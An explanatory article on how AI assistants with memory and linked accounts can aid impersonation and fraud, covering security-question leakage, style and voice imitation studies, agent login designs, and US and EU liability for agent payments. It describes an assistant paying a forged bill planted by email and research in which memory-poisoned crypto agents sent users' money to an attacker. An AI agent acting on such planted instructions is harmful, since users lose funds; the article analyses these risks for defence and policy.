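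The assistant's memory may be the only record of some of these facts. Bridget's dog died in the early 1990s, before anyone in the family had an email address. His name isn't in her credit file or on her tax return, and the first time anyone typed it may have been in January, when she asked the assistant for help with the speech. Security questions about pets, teachers and first kisses relied on people having no reason to write the answers down. People now have a reason when they ask an assistant for help with a seventieth birthday speech or advice about an old friend.

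Dynamic questions ask about money, so the connected accounts matter more than the saved memories. Bridget's bank connection shows what she paid the gas company last week, and her inbox has statements from the lender that financed her car. Some ChatGPT users can now also link their Experian credit report, which gives the assistant access to the records behind the questions. An assistant connected to these accounts may be able to retrieve a payment from this morning, whereas a database stolen in 2017 would not include a loan from 2024.

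Product design can reduce this risk. Claude keeps chats that used linked bank accounts out of memory and search, which would stop an attacker from finding a payment in an old conversation. An attacker who controlled the assistant while its bank connection was still live could, however, ask it to look up the payment again.

An assistant can also supply facts that its user never stated. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich asked language models to infer details such as age, income, location and place of birth from real Reddit users' comments. GPT-4, the most accurate model, matched human readers' answers on its first guess about 85% of the time. It used small clues, such as local slang or a remark about a junction on the way to work. Models have improved a great deal since, and an assistant with months of conversations has much more text to draw on than a handful of comments.

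Bridget has never told her assistant which high school she attended, but it knows the street in Toledo and can work out her age, and there are only a few high schools near that street. The assistant can help an impostor without being certain of the school. A company that allows three attempts relies on the impostor having hundreds of plausible answers to choose from, so a list of two or three schools removes that protection.

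Still, the true answer to a security question may not be the one the customer registered. Customers register nicknames and misspellings, and some lie. In Rabkin's small survey of 46 online banking users, most of them educated and comfortable with computers, 38% said they always answered truthfully and 13% said they usually gave false answers. If a customer gave her bank a false name for her first pet, an assistant that stores the real name poses little risk, unless she has also asked it to store the false one.

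Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how many of a bank's security questions an assistant could answer from months of a real person's memories. Studies of inference and of human acquaintances suggest it would do well. Friends whom users didn't trust with a password got 17% of answers right, and an assistant may have read eleven years of a user's email, which few friends have.

### Have breaches already given the answers away?

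One objection is that criminals already have these answers. Temoshok told PYMNTS that data breaches have made the information behind the questions "pretty much publicly available". If so, even though Paul's demonstration with Claude showed that people can get into Bridget's assistant, an impostor gains little by doing it, because he could buy her details more easily.

The best evidence on what attackers do with breached data comes from Google. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 350,000 attempts to hijack accounts, mostly from early 2018. In each attempt, Google had asked for proof beyond the password, and the study measured how often the hijacker gave up or failed.

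When hijackers had phished the password by tricking the user into typing it on a fake page, asking where the user had last logged in stopped only 10% of attempts, asking for the phone number on file stopped 26%, and security questions stopped 93%. Many hijackers skipped the security questions or left, and 78% of those who answered got them wrong.

This was months after the Equifax breach. Doerfler and colleagues write that breached data was easy to get in criminal circles, but they didn't see hijackers widely using any of it except passwords and secondary identities such as backup email addresses. They think the security questions held up because victims couldn't remember the right answers when the fake page asked for them.

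That explanation makes an assistant's memory look more valuable to a thief, because the memory doesn't depend on what the victim can recall under pressure. But the advantage is limited. Real owners answered their security questions correctly 78% of the time at an ordinary login, but only 38% of the time during account recovery. A hijacker who knew the true facts would presumably run into many of the same misspelled and invented answers.

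The study is also getting old. In 2018, most hijackers evidently didn't think it worth the effort to match one person's details across several stolen databases, but software can now do much more of that work. Google's sample of attacks aimed at a particular person was too small to support any conclusions about security questions. The other hijackers in the study were working through long lists of victims and could move on when an account was hard to get into. Someone who wanted Bridget's savings in particular might be more patient.

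It would be unwise to count on any names, birth dates, Social Security numbers or old addresses staying private, because so many companies have leaked them. This is true even though a single breach doesn't give every criminal the data. US prosecutors charged members of the Chinese military with the Equifax hack, for example, and an ordinary identity thief may never have seen that file.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on the question. It is close to decisive for Bridget's date of birth or her old street, since a credit file contains both. It is fairly strong for her mother's maiden name, which may be in public records. Claude's memory leaves out Social Security numbers, so a thief would do better with a stolen database. The objection is weak for questions about the dog, and weaker for last week's gas payment, which was made after the big breaches.

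Even where the objection holds, it gives Bridget's credit union no reason to keep asking security questions. If her old address is already for sale, knowing it doesn't prove the caller is Bridget, whether the caller bought it or found it in her assistant. Replacing such questions with a check on her phone would make both sources useless for that call. Asking about her most recent transaction instead, which sounds more private, would shut out people with old databases but let in anyone who could use her assistant.

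## Imitating the user's writing

Colleagues, relatives and support staff all take familiar phrasing as a sign of who is writing. If Bridget's sister received a message in Bridget's name that opened "I trust this finds you well", she would wonder who had written it, but she would probably answer one that sounded like Bridget. Few organizations test phrasing formally, and Bridget's bank never has. In 2018 the security company Trend Micro introduced software that does, by comparing emails in an executive's name with the executive's earlier writing.

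After a year, Bridget's assistant has a few hundred samples of her writing and can also read eleven years of her sent mail. Someone who obtained those texts could give them to a language model and ask for a message in her style.

Impostors used to imitate their victims' writing without AI. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes several murders in which the killer wrote to the victim's family in her name. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie on a cruise around the world and then emailed her family and friends as her for almost three years. He had noticed how often she used semicolons, so he used them too. The emails fooled some of the recipients for a time, but forensic linguists later found that he and Debbie used semicolons for different grammatical purposes.

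### Measuring a writing style

The linguists were practicing a form of stylometry, the measurement of writing habits such as word frequency, sentence length and punctuation. Authorship verification uses these measurements to decide whether the same person wrote two texts. Software typically turns each text into a list of numbers and calculates the distance between the lists. If the distance is below a threshold, it attributes both texts to the same author.

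Researchers set the threshold using texts whose authors they know. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) did this with Amazon reviews. On average, two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. The threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.265.

Forensic linguists often prefer the log-likelihood ratio, which also expresses how strong the evidence is. It is log(p₁/p₂), where p₁ is the probability of getting these measurements if one person wrote both texts, and p₂ is the probability if two people did. With base-10 logarithms, a score of 1 means the measurements are ten times as probable if the author is the same, and a score of −1 means they are ten times as probable if the authors are different. A score near 0 means they are about equally probable in either case.

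Subject matter can skew the results of these tests. Bridget and the other receptionist at the dental practice both write about appointments and insurance forms, so their emails share many words. Some methods therefore replace nouns, verbs and other content words with grammatical labels, then compare what is left, such as "the", "although" and commas.

### Fooling a stylometric test

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) studied imitation of 400 everyday authors of emails, news articles, forum posts and blogs. Most early research had used famous writers, whose work the models had probably seen in training. The researchers gave six language models five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another of that person's texts, and asked for a new version of that text in the person's style. They compared the new version with the original using verification software. For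 comparison, they had some of the models work from the summary alone. The table shows how often the software attributed GPT-4o's versions to the real author.

| Type of text | With five writing samples | With no samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News articles | 95% | 93% |
| Emails | 96% | 85% |
| Forum posts | 64% | 57% |
| Blogs | 19% | 8% |

The email result is less alarming for Bridget than it looks, because the last column shows that GPT-4o passed 85% of the time without having seen any of the person's writing. The software was evidently responding largely to what the emails were about. Providing writing samples added 11 percentage points. Going from two samples to ten made little difference, which suggests that a few hundred wouldn't help much either if the impostor simply pasted them into a prompt. A separate AI-text detector also identified most of the imitations.

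Zeng and Nini reduced the problem of shared content by having GPT-4o rewrite a different person's text in each target's style. They tried four prompting methods, from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and voted on them. They then applied six verification methods to the imitated emails, text messages and tweets. Most scores were negative, meaning the methods correctly rejected the imitations. The elaborate prompts did no better than the simple one.

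Some methods detected GPT-4o's imitations more easily than writing by other people. One method correctly rejected imitated emails at a 69% higher rate than genuine emails by someone else. Zeng and Nini think this is partly because people repeat themselves. Bridget, for example, has perhaps three ways of ending an email. GPT-4o varied its wording more than any of the people it imitated.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, but Gupta and Ishihara tested six models that were available in January 2026, using 100 Amazon reviewers chosen for their consistent style. Claude Opus passed as the target author 2.5% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%, while DeepSeek 3.2 and two versions of GPT-5.2 never passed. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying. Its reviews contained about 700 sentences taken word for word from the samples, whereas the reviewers had repeated only 58 sentences between two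 sets of their own reviews. Telling Gemini not to copy hardly changed this.

An impostor might not mind the copying, since Bridget's sister wouldn't recognize a sentence from an email to the plumber. More elaborate methods may also do better than prompting. Gupta and Ishihara cite experiments by Alperin and colleagues in which attacks using open-source models fooled verification systems up to 78% of the time. Still, the evidence suggests that someone who just pastes Bridget's emails into a chatbot would usually fail a careful stylometric test. That could help her show after a fraud that she didn't write a message, but it would do little to stop the fraud, because the people who receive her emails don't run such tests.

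### Fooling human readers

Human readers are easier to fool, especially if they don't know the writer. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a volunteer who had provided about ten years of private messages. The volunteer and several versions of a small language model answered the same questions, such as whether they preferred big cities or small ones. Judges ranked the answers by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Five strangers, who had read only a basic profile, ranked the best imitation above the real answers. Seven friends, who had known the volunteer for at least three years, picked the real answers most often. A help desk employee who has never met Bridget is in much the same position as the strangers.

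The method of imitation also matters. A model can be prompted to imitate someone, which leaves the model unchanged, or fine-tuned, which means training it further on that person's writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the two methods using the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Graduates of creative writing programs and AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in an author's style, and readers chose the closer imitation without knowing who wrote each passage.

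When the researchers only prompted the models, expert readers strongly preferred the human imitators' passages (odds ratio 0.16, where anything below 1 favors the humans). After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the ratio rose to 8.16, and the experts chose the AI passage about 74% of the time. A leading AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost was $81 per author.

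Fine-tuning on everyday writing seems to need much less text than fine-tuning on novels. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on about 75 of a person's emails, as many as Bridget sends in a few weeks. Evaluators rated more than half of the generated emails genuine, even though the researchers had primed them to be suspicious.

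People who know the writer are harder to fool. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 participants had three-minute text chats with either someone they knew or an AI imitating that person, then judged which it had been. The researchers imitated 12 people and fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each person's message history.

| Who was writing | How often participants took it for the person |
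| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25.0% |
| Fine-tuned Llama, no memory | 42.1% |
| Fine-tuned Llama, with memory | 44.4% |
| The real person | 70.5% |

The bottom row is a baseline for the others. It shows that participants mistook a real acquaintance for a machine almost 30% of the time. The best imitation was believed less often than the real person, but it cost less than $5 in computing. Participants who seldom texted the person were easier to fool, even when they were close friends or siblings. Most participants were computer science students in their early twenties who had used AI before, so an older relative might be fooled more often.

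A more recent experiment put the impostor and the real person in the same chat. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) first tested 30 people in groups of three friends. One friend chatted as himself, another impersonated him, and the third, the judge, had to tell them apart while all three discussed a task such as rescuing an elephant from a skyscraper. The rules barred personal questions. The judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, little better than chance, and those who were wrong reported 72% confidence on average.

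The researchers then used Gemini 1.5 Pro and an archive of 434,085 messages to build an AI impostor of Wellyanto. His friends picked the AI over another friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and over Wellyanto himself in 7 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the experiment can't establish whether the AI was more convincing than a friend or less convincing than Wellyanto. It does suggest that friends have trouble recognizing one another from style alone.

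When the AI gave itself away, it was often by overdoing the style. One friend noticed too many emojis, and another said it used "let's gooooo" too early in the conversation. It also didn't push back when someone called it incompetent, whereas Wellyanto would have.

All these judges knew they might be talking to an impostor, whereas Bridget's sister normally has no reason to suspect one. Real recipients may therefore be easier to fool than the judges were. The models were also old. Wellyanto and colleagues used one that Google has since withdrawn.

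### What memory adds to writing samples

An impostor who sounds like Bridget also needs to know her opinions if her sister asks what she thinks of their mother's new boyfriend. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly improved the imitation of everyday chat, while access to old messages helped more with opinions and preferences. Using more years of messages improved the imitation up to about eight years, but using more than that made it slightly worse, probably because people change.

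*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to predict individuals' opinions. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model used the transcripts to predict their answers to a long-running social survey. People don't always answer consistently, so the researchers repeated the survey two weeks later. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the original simulations matched participants' first answers 85% as accurately as their own second answers did.

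In November 2026 Park and colleagues published new results using Claude Opus 5.5. With only a person's demographic details, it predicted 60.4% of answers correctly, about the same as always guessing the most popular answer. With the person's interview, it got 69.4% right, and with their answers to other survey questions as well, 72.8%. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Reading people's interviews did not improve Claude's predictions of what they would do with real money in economic games.

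These figures measure opinions, not writing style. They suggest that an impostor with a detailed account of Bridget's life could guess many of her views nearly as well as she could repeat them. Her assistant has had a year of conversations with her, but she spent much of that time asking about recipes and invoices rather than describing her life.

Memory also supplies facts about relationships. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, adding memory to the fine-tuned model raised its average rating for seeming human from 3.50 to 4.17 on a seven-point scale when the topic was personal. The rating fell slightly on impersonal topics, partly because the model inserted remembered details where they didn't belong. One of Wellyanto's friends recognized him because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The AI received the same exchange but didn't use it.

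Participants in Shi and colleagues' experiment could reliably expose the AI by asking about current events or where it was, but that weakness may not last. An assistant with access to Bridget's calendar and the web can find out that she is at the dentists' conference on Thursday and that there is snow there. Her inbox also shows that her sister calls her "Bridge", that their mother is having her hip replaced next week, and that the sisters are splitting the cost of a home aide. An impostor with this information could ask Bridget's sister for money on the day she was expecting to send some.

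The assistant may also have examples of how Bridget writes to each person. Wellyanto and colleagues note that since August 2026, ChatGPT has been able to read, search and send a user's Apple Messages through a plugin. By contrast, a few hundred chats with an assistant would mostly show how she talks to an assistant.

### Context in phishing emails

Research on phishing gives some idea of how much context alone helps an impostor. Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person, usually with details about their life or work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment with 101 participants. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click a link, compared with 54% for personal emails written by AI software that had researched the recipients. Human experts' emails also had a 54% click rate. In a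 2026 study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, participants found AI-written emails based on public social media posts realistic and not very suspicious.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, studied which details make a phishing email more effective. They asked 180 working Americans about their jobs and had GPT-4o write each of them eight phishing emails. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace. Others added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a coworker and a shared project. With each step, the odds that a participant would say they'd click rose 28%, so the odds for the most personal emails were about 2.1 times (1.28³) those for the least personal.

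Average ratings of how convincing the emails were rose by only 2.4 points out of 100 per step, because details could also make an email less convincing. Participants trusted emails that fit their routines and grew suspicious when a detail was wrong or came through an unusual channel. Accurate, current records of someone's working life would help an impostor avoid such mistakes. However, the participants knew the emails were simulated, so their answers may not match what they would do at work.

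None of these phishing experiments depended on copying a particular person's style, which suggests that context matters more than style in getting someone to act on a single message. Style may matter more in conversation. In Shi and colleagues' chats, fine-tuned models without memory did much better than prompted models with it, and adding memory to the fine-tuned model raised its success rate by only about two percentage points. Bridget's sister might send money after one well-timed email, but if she started chatting, she would probably notice that an impostor didn't sound like Bridget.

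### Messages from the real account

An attacker may not need to imitate the user's writing if the message comes from the user's own account. An outsider who controlled Bridget's assistant might be able to send email from her address. Her sister would see it in the same thread as last week's messages about the home aide, so she would have little reason to examine the writing.

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) supports this objection. Lateral phishing comes from a compromised account inside the recipient's organization. In a test on roughly 9,000 employees, one of the most effective scenarios used a supervisor's account, and AI-written emails worked about as well as human-written ones. Some of the murderers Zeng and Nini describe also relied on the real account, since they texted from their victims' phones.

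The objection is persuasive for a short request such as "can you send the aide's money today?", which would work in almost anyone's style. Imitation becomes useful when the recipient hesitates and writes back. It matters more to an outsider who has read Bridget's memory but can't send from her account, because the outsider, posing as her, must explain why she is writing from an unfamiliar address.

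### Voice cloning

Her sister could settle the matter by calling Bridget on her usual number, but an incoming call from someone who sounds like Bridget proves less. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described a system that could imitate a voice from a three-second recording, and an assistant that Bridget talks to aloud may have hours of her speech if the company keeps the audio. Voice, unlike writing style, is also a formal identity check at some banks, which compare the caller with a voiceprint, a numerical description of the customer's voice. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own account at Lloyds Bank in Britain by typing in his date of birth and using a synthetic copy of his voice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted voiceprints. If Bridget's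 assistant had both her recordings and her date of birth, an outsider who got into it could obtain what he needed for both checks that Cox passed.

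## Signing in and paying on the user's behalf

An impostor who has Bridget's personal details, her writing and even her voice still has to convince somebody that he is Bridget. If he can steer her assistant, he may not have to, because her email provider and bank already give the assistant access to her accounts. An assistant that only knows things about her can leak details such as her mother's maiden name, but one that can act as her can also send emails and pay bills in her name.

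Bridget can take back the authority she gave her assistant, which she can't do with a leaked fact. For example, she can stop it from opening her inbox if she knows how she gave it access.

### Four ways to give an assistant authority

Assistants get authority over accounts mainly through limited access grants, live sessions, saved passwords and stored payment methods.

| Kind of authority | What the service sees | How long it lasts | How Bridget ends it |
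| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access grant (OAuth) | The assistant, acting with her permission | Often until she withdraws it | Removes the assistant from the account's connected apps |
| Session token | Bridget, already signed in | Minutes to months | Signs out, on every device if the site allows it |
| Saved password | Bridget, signing in | Until she changes it | Changes the password and ends open sessions |
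| Stored card | Her card, or a stand-in number | Until the card expires, sometimes longer | Deletes the card, or asks the issuer to block it |

Bridget used an access grant when she connected her email in August. Large services usually handle these grants through a standard called OAuth. The assistant sent her to her email provider's page, where she signed in and saw what the assistant would be allowed to do. When she agreed, the provider issued the assistant's company an access token, which at Google typically works for about an hour, and a refresh token, which the company uses to get new access tokens. The company never received her password. This is delegation, because the provider can tell the assistant apart from Bridget.

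A refresh token can last for years. Google cancels a token that goes unused for six months, and a token that covers Gmail stops working when the user changes her password. Otherwise she has to remove the assistant from the list of connected apps in her account.

OAuth can limit what the assistant does with the user's mail, for example by letting it read messages but not send them. It is much less effective at limiting which messages the assistant can read, so an assistant with permission to read a plumber's invoice can also read a password reset link from the user's pharmacy.

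A session token usually has no such limits. An assistant using a browser where Bridget is signed in can do whatever she could do on the site, unless the site requires step-up authentication first. This is impersonation even when she has agreed to it, because the site treats the assistant's actions as hers. The site may detect that the browser is running in a data center instead of in Ohio, and some sites block such visits.

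Each site sets its own time limit on sessions. A bank may end a session after ten idle minutes, while a shop may keep a customer signed in for months. For accounts that need two factors, NIST recommends a new login at least once a day and after an hour of inactivity. Signing out usually makes the site stop accepting the session token. Deleting the token from one browser does not, so a stolen copy might still work.

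With a saved password, the assistant can start a new session whenever the old one ends. The login looks like Bridget's, perhaps from a new device, and the site may ask for a second factor. If she later removes the password from the assistant, any session it has already opened can continue.

A shop can keep charging a stored card after it expires, because card networks send merchants the replacement number. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, instead handles each purchase separately. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the process. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and chosen card before each purchase and approves it with a face scan, fingerprint or similar check. The card network then issues a stand-in number with its own security code and expiration date. The charge goes to the real card, but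 neither the agent nor the shop receives that card's number.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes ChatGPT Wallet as the first wallet to let agents pay without the card details and to require a security check for every purchase. The check may become less strict, because OpenAI's goal is for agents to have more control eventually, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026).

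Steele writes that some retailers ban AI agents, and that others may block them by accident because their fraud filters treat automated checkouts as suspicious. OpenAI has asked websites to recognize Web Bot Auth, a method for checking signed requests from bots. A shop that did so could tell that an agent was visiting, so a browser purchase would look less like impersonation and more like delegation.

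### How dots sign in with saved passwords

OpenAI's cloud browser, which runs on the company's computers, would not sign in to websites until August 2026, when OpenAI added logins to ChatGPT Work, another of its agent products. Voorhees (2026), in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, says this appeals to him because he spends far too much time clicking around sites that need a login, looking at analytics and other data. When the agent reached a login page, it stopped and showed the user a form for the username, password and any two-factor code. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, a separate model first checked where the details would go and whether the page looked like phishing.

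On December 2 OpenAI began letting dots use logins that the user has already saved. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's release notes and help pages, these logins can come from ChatGPT's own password manager, a connected 1Password vault or the password manager on the user's phone. With 1Password, the user picks the saved login, checks the website's address and approves. OpenAI says the AI model does not see the password. The model does see the pages behind the login, since it has to work on them.

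The user approves a login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the website ends the session, so one approval might last ten minutes at one site and three months at another. OpenAI hasn't published a list of the sites it supports. To sign the dot out sooner, the user can clear its cookies in the cloud browser's settings. Disconnecting 1Password would stop new logins but presumably wouldn't end sessions that are already open.

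These measures make the password harder to steal, but someone who can steer a signed-in dot doesn't need it. Notebookcheck made the same point about the August version under the heading "The password is not the problem".

OpenAI has other rules for what a dot may do once it has signed in. Xcelcor reports that the user must take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, and that a dot should ask before making a payment or a booking. The user can also have the dot ask before it opens each new site, which OpenAI recommends over letting it open any site without asking. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. OpenAI says its defenses against hidden instructions reduce but do not eliminate the risk of unwanted actions. Xcelcor suggests trying the feature first on accounts where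 an error would do little harm, and adding a bank account only after that.

If the rule on sensitive actions holds, an outsider who steered Bridget's dot could look around her accounts but couldn't change her passwords and lock her out.

### Muse and Claude

Meta's Muse can store passwords itself, but since October its users have been able to use 1Password instead. 1Password launched a service for approved sign-ins by AI agents, starting with Muse and xAI's Grok Bot (Levytam, 2026, *1Password Lets AI Agents Sign In Without Seeing Your Passwords*). The agent asks for a login at the sign-in page, and the user approves or denies it in 1Password, much as with a dot.

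The products seem to differ more in what happens after login. OpenAI says the user has to make money transfers herself. Muse is supposed to ask first, but a setting such as Matt Robb's "always allow" lets it proceed without asking. A user tired of approving requests can remove much of the protection with one click.

Claude's version is narrower because the user approves logins for each task, so Claude "never has standing access to your vault", as Anthropic puts it. 1Password fills the password directly into the page in the user's browser without passing it through Anthropic's systems. While Claude controls the browser, the 1Password extension hides itself and offers only the logins the user has approved. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* reports that Claude's access ends when the task is complete. That refers to the stored login,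 and the website's session may well stay open in the browser afterward.

### The confused deputy

None of these designs deals fully with a program that uses valid authority for the wrong person. The programmer Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had no permission to change the billing file gave its name when asking the compiler to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the company's bills.

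Bridget's assistant could make the same mistake with her money. She has told it to pay her household bills and to ask her about anything over $200. The assistant's connection to her bank only lets it read transactions, so suppose she also lets it sign in to the bank's website with her saved password and use the bill payment page.

1. An outsider emails her what looks like a gas bill for $163, with new bank details for the gas company.
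2. The assistant finds the email. It has permission to read her mail because she gave it an access grant in August.
3. It takes the bill as part of the job she gave it. The amount is under $200, so it doesn't ask her.
4. It signs in to the bank. The password is correct, and the bank recognizes the browser from last month.
5. It enters the new account details and pays. The bank sees a signed-in customer paying a bill.

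Every credential was valid, but Bridget didn't want this payment. The assistant was authorized to read her email, and the password it gave the bank was hers, but neither the email provider nor the bank could tell that she meant to pay her actual gas company. The assistant had that information, but it took the payment details from the outsider. A longer password wouldn't have prevented this, nor would a code texted at login if Bridget had supplied it.

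People fall for false bills too. The FBI counted about $2.8 billion in reported losses in 2024 from business email compromise, which often involves changing the payment details on an invoice. But an assistant might skip a check that a careful bookkeeper might make, such as phoning the gas company about a new bank account.

A dot that followed OpenAI's rules would hand over to Bridget before the transfer. She could then catch the fraud if she noticed that the account was new. But on a busy morning at the dental practice, she might see "gas, $163" and tap yes without checking the account.

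### Agents that sent cryptocurrency to the wrong address

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), a Princeton-led study by Atharv Singh Patlan and colleagues, tested this kind of failure on agents that handle cryptocurrency. It used ElizaOS, open-source software for building agents that can hold a digital wallet, sign transactions and talk to people on platforms such as Discord and X. *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, by d'Oleire Uquillas, reports that bots built on ElizaOS were managing more than $25 million.

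The researchers showed that someone chatting with an agent could get it to store a false rule about where to send money, an example of memory poisoning. When a different user later asked for an ordinary transfer, the agent followed the stored rule and sent that user's money to the attacker's address, through a wallet that was working as designed. The false rule persisted across platforms and sessions.

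The researchers measured how often this happens using more than 150 tasks, including swapping tokens and voting in online organizations, and over 500 attacks. They tested four language models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Claude and Gemini. Basic defenses stopped most attempts to give the agents malicious instructions directly in a prompt. Planted memories were much harder to stop, and even the strongest models acted on them more than half the time.

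Asking the user to confirm each transaction didn't help much. The agent asked for permission but filled in the attacker's address as the default. Cryptocurrency addresses are long strings of letters and digits, so few people would notice. Training a model further on security cut the success rate of planted memories to about 2% on simpler tasks, but d'Oleire Uquillas cautions that this defense might not hold up in more complex ones.

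The results don't fully apply to Bridget. The ElizaOS agent shared one memory among many users, so a stranger could write to it by talking to the agent. Only Bridget talks to her assistant, so a stranger would have to reach its memory through an email or a web page. The success rate of more than half covers only what agents did once the false memory was in place, not how hard it is to plant one. The models are also old. The finding about confirmation has probably aged better, because it depends on what the person sees on the screen rather than on how capable the model is.

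Cryptocurrency transfers also involve no bank, so the victim can't ask anyone to reverse one once it has gone through, whereas Bridget can at least phone her bank about the $163.

### Who bears the loss in the United States

Whether the bank has to refund the user depends on whether the payment was "unauthorized". Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer started without actual authority and that didn't benefit the consumer. The consumer's loss from an unauthorized transfer is usually small. Someone whose card or password has been stolen owes at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, and up to $500 if she takes longer. She can owe more for later transfers if she doesn't report one within 60 days after it appears on a statement, but carelessness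 doesn't raise any of these limits.

There is an exception when a customer has given someone her card or login. That person's transfers don't count as unauthorized unless she has already told the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official commentary, this exception makes her fully liable when a relative or co-worker goes beyond what she allowed.

Regulation E predates AI agents, and it can support either side in a dispute about one. Bridget's bank would compare her assistant to the co-worker. She gave it her login and told it to pay bills, and it paid one it shouldn't have. The bank could also argue that no other person started the transfer, because the assistant is only software she uses. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, gives that argument some support. The act covers contracts, not bank refunds, but its drafters explain that a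 person who uses an automated program as a tool is generally responsible for the results.

Bridget would say that the outsider initiated the transfer through her assistant. She never gave him her login or any authority, and she got nothing from the payment. The commentary counts a transfer as unauthorized when the person who made it got the customer's card or login by fraud or robbery. In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that this includes a thief who tricks a customer into revealing her login details. Bridget could add that Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, so the exception for a person she gave access to may not cover a program. The bank would presumably reply that she had given access to the company that runs it.

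The bank's argument looks stronger if no outsider was involved, for example if the assistant misread a genuine bill and paid $163 instead of $16.30. Bridget's looks stronger if hidden instructions made the assistant pay somebody she had never heard of. The false gas bill falls in between. If she had believed the bill and paid it herself, banks would normally call the payment authorized and refuse a refund, and it isn't obvious why she should get one when her software treated the bill as genuine and paid it.

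Credit cards come under different legal rules, which cap a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. The cap doesn't cover use by anyone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority means that the cardholder's own conduct made it reasonable to think the other person could act for her. That wording may favor the card company when a customer has knowingly connected her card to an agent. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, and OpenAI says Wallet preserves a card's existing protections for eligible disputes. The fingerprint that Wallet requires should stop many unwanted purchases, but it also gives the card company good evidence that the customer approved a purchase she later disputes.

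The assistant's maker might also owe her something. Regulation E can apply to a company that issues a customer a means of making transfers from her bank account, if the company doesn't hold the account and has no agreement with the bank. It seems unsettled whether this covers an AI agent with a saved login.

The best-known court case about shopping agents concerns whether they may access a site, not who pays when they buy the wrong thing. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent could shop in customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon complained that the agent passed itself off as an ordinary Chrome browser. In March 2026 a federal judge in California sided with Amazon in a preliminary ruling, finding that the agent probably had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity appealed. If that reasoning stands, a user's consent won't always be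 enough to give her agent the right to access a site.

### The European rules

OpenAI extended dots to Plus and Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland on December 2. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) says the launch there was delayed for regulatory approvals. Wallet is still only for users in the US, where Plus subscribers got it the same day.

EU law requires a stronger check for online payments. Under its rules on strong customer authentication, a bank generally has to ask for two independent proofs of different kinds before the payment is made. The approval must also be tied to the exact amount and payee, and the customer must be able to see both. If Bridget lived in Dublin, a payment of €163 to a new account would normally bring up a request in her banking app. An agent could pay without her involvement where an exemption applies. Banks may skip the check for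 online payments of up to €30, within limits on how many a customer can make in a row, for payees on a list the customer has approved, and for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee after the first one.

If the bank skips the check, the customer is better protected than in the US and bears none of the loss from an unauthorized payment unless she acted fraudulently. If the bank did the check, she normally bears up to €50, or the whole loss if she was grossly negligent. The bank has the burden of proof, and a record that someone used her login isn't enough by itself to show that she authorized the payment.

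Lawyers could still argue about what Bridget authorized. A payment counts as authorized if the customer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. They could argue that Bridget consented when she told her assistant to pay the bills, or at the latest when she tapped yes in the banking app. They could also argue that she consented only to paying the gas company, not a stranger. This second argument is hard to make if her phone showed her the stranger's account, and easier if the bank relied on an exemption and showed her nothing. The bank might answer that she was grossly negligent to give an AI agent her password, but that would be awkward to tell customers while password managers and AI companies encourage them to do it.

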